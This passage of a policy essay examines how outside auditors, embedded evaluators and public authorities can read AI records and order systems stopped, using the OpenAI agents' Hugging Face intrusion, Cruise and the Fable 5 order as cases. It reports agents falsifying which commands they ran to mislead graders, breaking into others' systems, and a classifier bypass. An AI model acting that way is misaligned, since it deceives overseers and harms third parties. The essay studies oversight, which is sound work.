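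What OpenAI should repair depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they had only been trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have hidden the answers better. Agents that try to mislead whoever grades them are a problem for every test the company runs, and for its logs. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases they saw were small in scale.

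Their account also kept changing as they read more. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, but it invited them back to clear up questions about how it had assembled the data, and then to look at a fuller set of transcripts. Cotra told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the team did not understand how the agents had organised themselves until the last day. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan, the outsiders would probably have published a much poorer account without knowing it.

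The terms of the visit limited what the investigators could find out. OpenAI set the dates and the questions. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, "arguably not even the most important parts". The team could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information, but the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions. They said it had not, except as noted in the text.

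The data also omitted a small fraction of the relevant activity. The three investigators could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the attackers' own reasoning often swayed it. The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that they were not confident they would have caught it.

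This is good evidence that outsiders who read the records can correct an account, but much weaker evidence that they can do so against a company's wishes. OpenAI was running its own investigation at the same time and published its report on the same day, 26 August, so nobody can say how much it would have corrected by itself. Hugging Face's staff and software, not the outsiders, ended the intrusion, and an internal alert led OpenAI to the cause, nine days before the outsiders' first visit.

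### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that safety work needs time to catch up with the models, citing the Hugging Face incident as a reason. As a first step, he proposed that every company at the frontier give a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would verify that the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and help assess both how the company trains its models and the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, as Nolan (2026) reported the same day in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would adopt the same kind of access, according to Outlook India's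 *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Permanent access would address several of the problems in the July investigation. Evaluators already inside the company in late May might have heard about the first messages between agents. They would have had weeks to learn the agents' vocabulary and could have asked for records that nobody had thought to include in a dataset.

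In difficult negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic later dropped some of these demands and announced terms on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks at the company, its hardware, and roughly the same access as its internal risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can object publicly to those redactions as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks.

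OpenAI's best-documented embedded review took place from 21 July to 11 August, before Altman's pledge. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several weaknesses. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI told them it had since repaired the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

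| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face investigation | Messages and about 1,300 transcripts, in OpenAI's offices | A full report; OpenAI could redact, and they could flag important redactions |
| OpenAI, monitoring pilot | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | A broad summary; they could not disclose redactions |
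| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than the first tier | Findings without approval; they can challenge redactions publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what an internal risk team sees, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | The same as the second tier |

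METR's position has improved a good deal. In 2025, it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. METR's non-public evidence came from written answers, interviews with key employees, and existing internal documents that Anthropic shared. Such a review can test the company's reasoning, but the company still chooses the documents. An evaluator with an employee's access can also look for documents the company didn't offer.

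It is not yet clear how often that happens. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he proposed that Congress make them one of five elements of a law on frontier AI. The blogger thezvi, responding in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the original commitments but argued that neither company had delivered full employee-like access, because protecting intellectual property had proved expensive and awkward. The published exclusions support his point about access, although Anthropic's terms on publication are more generous than any an AI company had previously offered in the cases described here.

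One of those exclusions is customer data, so METR's team could spend a year at the developer without seeing a loan application. The team might learn that the model tends to read a blank field as zero, but somebody would have to audit the bank to learn that its agent was turning people away as a result.

### What state laws add

OpenAI and Anthropic gave outsiders access voluntarily and chose who received it. State legislators have begun to write outside checks into law, and their approaches differ mainly in how much they let the company decide.

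The firmest requirement is Illinois's SB 315, which mandates annual audits of frontier developers starting in 2028. Because the duty falls on the developer, the developer would ordinarily hire and pay the auditor, much as companies do for audits of their financial accounts.

California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, offered AI developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage if a private body certified their models as acceptably safe. The state's Attorney General would approve the certifying bodies, and a developer could choose which one to apply to. The developer would have to give that body enough information to satisfy it, but a developer that did not want a certificate could keep its records to itself. The certifying bodies would report every year to the Attorney General and the legislature. They could also withdraw a certificate, which would end the developer's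 legal protection but not shut down the model.

AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would have required anyone carrying out an AI audit mandated by state law to enrol first with a state agency, where members of the public could report misconduct. Auditors would have delivered their reports to the organisation they audited. The bill would not have created a new right to see logs or changed who pays for audits. It would have made it easier to find out whether an auditor had a bad record, which is useful when companies choose their own auditors. Connecticut has taken a more tentative approach, with a pilot for independent verification.

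None of these measures would let an auditor switch off a system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) finds that American state AI laws in general impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but also give no one the power to halt a system in operation. Perez proposes that the law guarantee independent evaluators access to the evidence needed to decide whether to stop a system. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not have confined the investigators to a few weeks of its choosing.

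### How independent is the auditor?

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on each of three scales. They argue that calling an auditor simply independent or not, as lawmakers and companies tend to do, is too crude for these systems.

The first score depends on the principal, meaning whoever controls the auditor. A company that reviews itself gets 0, and a second team under the same managers gets 1. A separate organisation that the company pays gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if somebody other than the company appoints and pays it, and the company cannot refuse it access.

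The second concerns the "substrate": the model, training data, tools, safety filters and computers that a system depends on. If an auditor reads logs with an AI that shares components with the system under audit, both may miss the same things. An auditing agent that runs on the model it is checking gets 0. The top grade requires a check that does not rely on a similar model, such as a person repeating the crucial step by hand.

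The evidence scale scores records by who could have altered them without anyone noticing. An agent's own account of its actions gets 0. Logs get 1 if the company can change them but the agent cannot. Records get 2 if an outside party holds a fingerprint that would reveal later changes, and 3 if special hardware also prevents anyone from inventing an entry. Each record should also include a statement of what it covers, since unaltered records can still be incomplete.

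The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. Suppose the bank pays an outside firm to read logs that the bank supplies, and the firm reads them with a model from the same family as the loan agent's. The firm scores 2 for its principal and 1 for its evidence. Its substrate grade is low, and is 0 if it uses the identical model, so the overall grade is at most 1. If a public authority appointed and paid the firm, the principal grade would rise to 3, but the overall grade would not change because the bank could still have altered the logs.

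Shared models matter because they can make the auditor's AI fail on the same payslips as the loan agent. Suppose the loan agent misreads one payslip in five, and the auditor's AI, checking the same payslips, also fails on one in five. If their failures are independent, both fail on 4 per cent of payslips. More generally, when each fails with probability *p* and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). That is 12 per cent with a correlation of 0.5, and 20 per cent with perfect correlation, in which case the auditor catches none of the agent's mistakes.

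Adding more copies of the auditor helps little. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula, *n* auditing agents with correlation ρ are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent agents, and adding more can never bring the total above two. A single auditor built on different components could do better than a large panel of similar ones.

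Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit, in which a real audit team uses a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs, would reveal 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure is weak evidence because it depends on two values they chose rather than measured. They assume that the first agent shares 90 per cent of the second agent's misses, and that the internal team reports a fault 60 per cent of the time. Their finding that the audit reveals no faults in half of the categories they consider is more robust, because it holds whatever those two values are.

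The Hugging Face investigation would score badly on this scheme. The investigators came from separate organisations and took no payment, but OpenAI had picked them. They relied on a model that had joined the attack for much of their reading, though people checked some of its work. OpenAI supplied the logs, and agents had already falsified parts of some of them. An overall grade of 0 or 1 seems fair, yet the investigators changed what the public knew about the incident in important ways. The grade is better read as a warning about what an audit could have missed than as a judgement of what it found. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a badly designed audit with a high grade yields only "well-attested irrelevance".

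### Objections to outside auditors

Critics have long complained that auditors depend on the people they audit, since an auditor who embarrasses a client may lose the client. The White House Accord does nothing to prevent this. As Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, it calls for outside assessments without saying who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but her description of what the accord omits is accurate.

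METR avoids the most obvious form of dependence by taking no payment from the companies for its assessments. It accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the July investigation, but that is unlikely to sway it, since it reported raising commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its dependence on companies for access is harder to avoid. Wijk and colleagues disclosed that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this had influenced some of their decisions in drafting and redacting the report, though they stood by their conclusions. A commercial firm that hopes to be hired again will feel this pressure more than a nonprofit that takes no fee.

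Financial auditing offers a partial remedy. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, which made a board committee, instead of managers, responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor, and created a public body to inspect the auditors. AI companies could immediately let a board committee hire their auditors. A legal right of access would do more, since an evaluator whom the company cannot shut out has less reason to soften its findings.

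Companies worry that outsiders will leak their secrets. An evaluator may soon work for a rival, and a group that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models. In the other, they systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

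Existing arrangements include ways to reduce this risk. In OpenAI's pilot, the evaluators used company devices that never left the building. At Anthropic, binding agreements cover the METR team, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team sees. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, told The Indian Express that nuclear and aviation companies also care about their intellectual property but still give outsiders access. However, investigators who can read logs only in the company's offices will read fewer of them.

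There may also be too few people who can do the work. In 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, tested OpenAI's models before release, investigated the Hugging Face incident and probed both companies' monitoring systems. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners that banking supervisors place inside large banks, but Krell replied that those examiners work in whole teams and follow procedures established over decades. Six people with an employee's access will also have more documents than they can read.

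He is probably right about the numbers, although six evaluators are still more than most developers have. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and enough access to models. Less specialised staff can also do some of the work. Desai describes a new service that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. A bank could use such a service long before enough people understand how a frontier model can deceive its testers. Until there are more of these people, though, developers will keep turning to the same few organisations, and the whole industry could end up sharing METR's blind spots.

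The last objection is that an auditor who finds something terrible can only report it. METR has no power to make Anthropic withdraw a model, and neither would an auditor under the accord. Supporters answer that auditors should not have this power, because anyone who can halt a product worth billions becomes one of its managers, will face lawsuits and lobbying, and may start to soften findings to avoid having to act on them. They would leave the decision to the state or to a board committee that receives the auditor's report. Amodei favors the state. According to The Decoder, he wants qualified third parties to test models for the gravest risks, and a government agency, like the one that certifies American aircraft, to have the power to block or withdraw a model that fails.

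Publication puts pressure on a company, and a board that ignored a public warning would find it hard to claim later that it had not known. But it works slowly. The Hugging Face investigators published their findings six weeks after the attack. An evaluator inside Anthropic who found a fault in a running model could tell the company immediately, but would then have to wait for the company to act.

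## The case for public authorities that can read records and order a stop

A public authority with the right legal powers can demand the records, order the company to stop the system, and fine it for each day it refuses, without waiting for the company to act. Supporters of such powers point to the people who suffer the harm. The bank's self-employed applicants did not choose its agent and have no contract with the company that trained the model. If the bank's directors investigate for a month while the agent keeps running, the applicants suffer the harm for that month without having had a say. An applicant could sue, but would first have to suspect that a blank payslip field, and not an ordinary credit decision, had led to the letter.

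An authority can also order a whole industry to stop at once, so that no company loses customers by stopping alone or risks an antitrust suit by agreeing with its rivals to stop.

Aviation regulators have had these powers for decades. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, on 10 March 2019, Boeing could recommend that airlines stop flying the aircraft, but only governments could make them. China grounded it on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which had certified the aircraft, still said on the 12th that it saw no basis for grounding it, then did so the next day. The power to ground an aircraft is of little use if the regulator relies too much on its own earlier approval.

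### What a European authority may read

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives public authorities the most detailed powers over AI. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, including those that assess whether a person is creditworthy. Suppose the bank were in the EU and had bought its agent from a software firm, which had built it on another company's model. The software firm would be the provider and the bank the deployer. The company that trained the model would come under separate rules for general-purpose models.

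Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people recognise when the system presents a risk, notice substantial changes to it, and monitor it in use. The article lists particular fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. The software firm could therefore argue that it complies even if the log omits how the agent computed an applicant's income.

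Articles 19 and 26(6) require the software firm and the bank to each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. A bank must keep them with the records that financial law already requires. An official who starts an inquiry in the tenth week should therefore still find the bank's log. The company that trained the model may have deleted its copy after 30 days, because neither article applies to it in that role.

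Article 21 of the European Union law gives a national authority access to the automatically generated logs that the provider controls. The authority must make a "reasoned request" explaining why it wants them. To get the bank's own copy, the authority can use its general powers to supervise products on the market, which Article 74 extends to deployers.

Article 74 also gives the authority full access to the documentation and to the data that the provider used to train, validate and test the system, remotely if necessary. The authority can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after it has exhausted the tests and checks that the data and documentation allow, or found them insufficient. For a bank's lending system, the authority is normally the country's financial supervisor, which already inspects the bank.

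These powers go well beyond those of the auditors described above. Unlike METR's team at Anthropic, which cannot see customer data, a supervisor could ask the bank for the log entries on self-employed applicants, subject to duties of confidentiality. The supervisor would not need the bank's consent.

### What a European authority may stop

Article 14(4)(e), the Act's best-known stop provision, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The deployer appoints those people, so in this example a loan officer or another member of the bank's staff would control the button. The Act does not define a safe state. For the lending agent, it might mean stopping without sending a half-written letter or losing an application from the queue.

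Under Article 26(5), the bank must suspend its use of the agent if it has reason to think that the agent may present a risk even when staff follow the provider's instructions. It must also inform the software firm and the authority without undue delay. However, the bank has to recognise the risk before it can act on this duty.

If the bank does nothing, the national authority can step in. Under Article 79, it evaluates a system that it has sufficient reason to think presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it. The company has at most 15 working days to comply, and the authority can set a shorter deadline. If the company fails to act in time, the authority must itself prohibit or restrict the system on its national market, or withdraw or recall it. If a system follows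 the Act's rules but still presents a risk, Article 82 lets the authority require measures to remove that risk.

The evaluation comes before those 15 days begin, and Perez points out that the Act sets no deadline for the authority's decision.

No public authority may use the built-in stop. An authority can order a recall, which the Act defines broadly enough to include disabling a system already in use. But the order goes to a company, which has to carry it out. Perez found four actors in the Act with some power to halt a system: the human overseer, the deployer, the provider and the national authority. The Act specifies whom each must inform, but requires none of them to confirm that the system has stopped. Responsibility can also move to a firm with less control. If the bank changed the agent substantially, it would take over the provider's duties, while the software firm would owe the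 bank only cooperation, information and reasonable technical access.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the general-purpose models that many AI systems are built on. Under Article 91 it can require a company to supply documentation and information. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a risk on a European scale, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can appoint independent experts for this. Article 93 lets it ask the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

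These powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems were due the same day, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Until December 2027, an authority that wanted the bank's log would have to rely mainly on banking, consumer and data protection law.

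### Forty instruments, seven binding stops

Elsewhere, laws written for AI contain even less about stopping it. Perez examined forty instruments, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and the safety frameworks of AI companies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it. Only the first three in the table below target a system in operation.

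| Instrument | What triggers the stop | Who orders it or carries it out | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A risk or a breach of the rules | The deployer or provider; a national authority; the Commission for general-purpose models | The running system, by private hands; its availability, by public order |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Imminent harm to life or body | The head of any central government agency | The running system |
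| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | A serious incident | The developer or provider; a state agency | The running system and its availability |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | A breach of safety duties, after an investigation | The Minister of Science and ICT | The company's provision of the system |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Illegal content; refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | The provider; regulators | The content; the service |
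| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI | A major security threat; refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | The provider; regulators | The service |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A licensee disables the labelling of AI-made content | The provider, by revoking the licence; public lawyers, by suing | One licensee's use |

Korea's older law has the most direct wording. The head of any central agency may ask a company to activate an "emergency shutdown" when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. The official does not need to prove a breach of any rule or wait for the company to report one. But the law only lets the science minister recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown. A company could therefore receive a binding request to use a shutdown it never built, though not having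 one might count as good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, since so many officials share it and no office specialises in it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions the emergency shutdown only once, in a provision on funding research into how to implement it.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides the work more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. Deployers and users must record the incident and report it promptly. State agencies can require suspension or recall when necessary, without first showing that the company failed to act. Systems already running when the law took effect have a transition period of 12 months, or 18 in health, education and finance. During that period, the authority can also order a system suspended or shut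 down if it decides that the system risks serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. Perez considers Vietnam's the most complete allocation of responsibilities in any national law he studied, though the law is still too new to have a track record.

His count understates what governments can do because he left out laws, such as vehicle codes, that regulate older activities in which AI is now used. A banking supervisor may be able to restrict automated lending under powers that predate AI. In both American cases below, the government also used law not written for AI.

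### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would be the first American statute to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office argues that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down. The bill would therefore require companies to have that ability and give a public authority the power to order a shutdown, which would avoid the gap in Korea's law.

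It covers any company that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a system whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing. The Department of Homeland Security would review both thresholds every year. A covered company must be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

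The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order, acting through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, which means one of the following:

- somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
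- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a mechanism for monitoring it or shutting it down;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last of these is so broad that it might cover minor misbehaviour, although the Secretary's response has to be proportionate. The definition is also surprisingly narrow in one respect, because it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people deliberately probe a system for weaknesses. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a structured test, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill did not apply to the most serious incident of the year. The Secretary could have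 answered that the test ended when the agents reached somebody else's computers. The drafters could remove this doubt by adding a sentence to the bill.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its telemetry (the data it sends back about its operation). It must also notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must then verify this through an audit, an inspection or other forensic work. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The European Act has no equivalent requirement to check that a system has stopped.

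The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, but must obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. According to Perez, the bill went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and had not become law by 4 October 2026.

### Cruise and the missing footage

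On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met officials of California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day and played them a video. According to the department, the footage ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging that followed. The department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the complete video on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the whole video at the meeting. On 24 October the department suspended the company's permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver, with immediate effect. Its reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public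 and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video at several meetings with officials, but that a poor internet connection had interfered. The employees had also chosen to rely on the video instead of describing the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash to the federal road safety agency.

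The car's cameras had recorded everything that mattered. The dispute was over what the officials had seen, and it would not have arisen if they could have taken the footage directly from the car or Cruise's servers. A second agency with its own access to the evidence exposed the problem.

California could act without a trial because Cruise needed a permit to operate. A company that needs a permit puts its business at risk if the regulator doubts its candour, so it has a strong reason to volunteer bad news. The stop was also fairly narrow. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver, and the department told it what it had to do to regain the suspended permits, although it set no end date. But the suspension came 22 days after the crash, and the driverless cars stayed on the road until then.

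### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government moved much faster in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. To prevent people from using Fable 5 for cyberattacks, Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected.

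On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called. Accounts of Friday differ. An official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take down two models because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

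The written order, an export-control directive, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and by about 10 p.m. Fable 5 was unavailable.

The government has not published the directive. Nolan (2026) reports that the reasons included fears about cybersecurity, concern that people in China had gained unauthorised access, and the warning from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. As Anthropic understood it, the evidence was a narrow technique for bypassing the safeguards, which amounted to asking the model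 to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known. The company argued that if such a finding justified recalling a model, no developer could release a new one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted it to do so through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic later tested the technique on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one attack demonstration that had worried people. Anthropic was defending its own product, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion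 to what the researchers had found. A source familiar with the government's thinking disagreed, saying that a quick repair or a voluntary pause by Anthropic would have prevented the order.

On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Its letter did not mention any change for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

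The directive concerned users' nationality, but the fix was a filter that treats all nationalities alike, and foreign users regained access along with everyone else. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. Officials apparently wanted to take the model offline and used the most readily available law that would let them.

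Supporters of public power see the episode as proof that a government can halt a leading model within five hours of sending a letter. No board or auditor has done anything similar to a product with so many users. The episode is much weaker evidence that the government can tell when a model should be halted.

### Objections and remedies

In less obvious cases than these, most stopping powers depend on a company admitting that something is wrong. Under Article 26(5), the bank decides whether it has reason to think its agent presents a risk, and judges this against instructions that the software firm wrote. The lending unit could explain the refusal rate by deciding that self-employed people are worse risks this year, and never tell the supervisor. Perez found that only two risk-based triggers, Korea's emergency shutdown and Vietnam's transitional power, do not depend on the company's judgement.

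He proposes several changes to the European Act. A deployer should be able to see how the provider tested the system, and should report serious incidents to the authority and the provider at the same time, instead of to the provider first as it does now. If a deployer supplies credible evidence that a system should stop, the authority should have to evaluate it and give a reasoned decision by a fixed date. These changes would help a bank that wanted to report a fault in a product it had bought, but not applicants whose bank preferred to stay silent. A branch manager who can report the problem is a better safeguard for them. The EU's directive on whistleblowers protects employees who report breaches of the AI Act. In California and Connecticut, AI-specific protection covers only reports about catastrophic risks by certain safety staff at frontier developers.

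Engineers have suggested a more radical approach, in which AI chips stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorisation. Someone would still have to decide whether to renew it, and on what evidence.

The officials who receive that evidence may not be able to evaluate it. Developers in California must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and from January 2027 New York's law will require such reports to go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Perez observes that neither statute specifies what the recipient should do with a report or ensures that it has the expertise to respond. In June 2026, the obvious check was to try Amazon's technique on older models. Anthropic did this and published the results. The government published no such comparison, although CAISI employs people who could have made one.

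One remedy is to involve the experts earlier. An executive order of June 2026 asks officials to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers would give the government up to 30 days with a new model before wider release. Anthropic has promised early access to its models and safeguards, and staff to work alongside the government's testers. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it is also drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing safeguards). The scale would measure how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it permits, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. Officials could use such a scale to give reasons for waiting or acting that others could check. They should be wary of adopting it unaltered, because the companies drafting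 it would also be subject to it.

Critics worry more about officials who know enough but have other motives. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) traced the June order partly to a clash of personalities. Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity. If they meant the June executive order, its section on frontier models disclaims any power to require a licence or prior approval. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration and the company had already been in a bitter standoff for four months. One person familiar with the events called the result a "de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would no longer dare to cross the White House. Companies that fear an order may also obey requests that no law supports, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's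 request.

This shows why the same officials should not choose the target, set the standard and judge the appeal, though it does not show that the security concern was a pretext. Anthropic wants Congress to write the rules into law and apply them equally to all frontier developers. The AI Kill Switch Act would narrow the government's discretion somewhat. It probably would not have authorized the June order, because Amazon's report described no deaths, no sabotaged shutdown and no model pursuing its own goals. But the Secretary of Homeland Security, a political appointee, would still decide whether an incident had occurred and would hear the first appeal.

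In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi thought the grounds for the June order absurd but still argued that the White House absolutely needs to be able to have such a model taken offline for a good reason, and that it deserves some deference when it declares an emergency. He also judged that Anthropic would plausibly win a legal challenge but could not in practice bring one. If so, a right of appeal is not enough, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer to negotiate.

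An order that expires automatically can end even if the company is afraid to challenge it. Perez proposes that every emergency order state its reasons, identify the activity that must stop, and lapse after a short period unless the authority shows that it is still necessary. It should also set the conditions for resuming and say who may certify that the company has met them. If the June directive had followed these rules, Anthropic would have known on the first evening what it had to repair, and the government would have had to justify the order again within days. Perez points out that the AI Kill Switch Act sets no time limit or conditions for resuming, so a company that lost its appeal could stay shut down indefinitely.

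European practice is closer to his proposal. Under the EU's general rules on market surveillance, which apply to corrective orders under the AI Act, an authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and, unless the matter is too urgent, hear the company first. Italy's data protection authority showed in 2023 that an urgent stop can come with conditions. At the end of March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. In April the authority published a list of required changes with deadlines, and ChatGPT was back by the end of that month.

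Reasons and deadlines make an order easier to contest, but an authority still needs reliable records to support the order. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve its weights and telemetry only once the order arrives. If the company had edited its logs the week before, government inspectors would receive the edited version and might have no way to tell that it had been changed.

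## The case for records that reveal tampering

The inspectors could detect the edit if somebody outside the company had kept a short fingerprint of the log since before that week. Some cryptographic fingerprints let their holder check a whole log, or a single entry, without trusting the company that kept it. Supporters think this would settle much of the argument over whom to trust. A board that doubts its managers, an auditor who doubts a client and a supervisor who doubts a bank could all run the same check and get the same answer.

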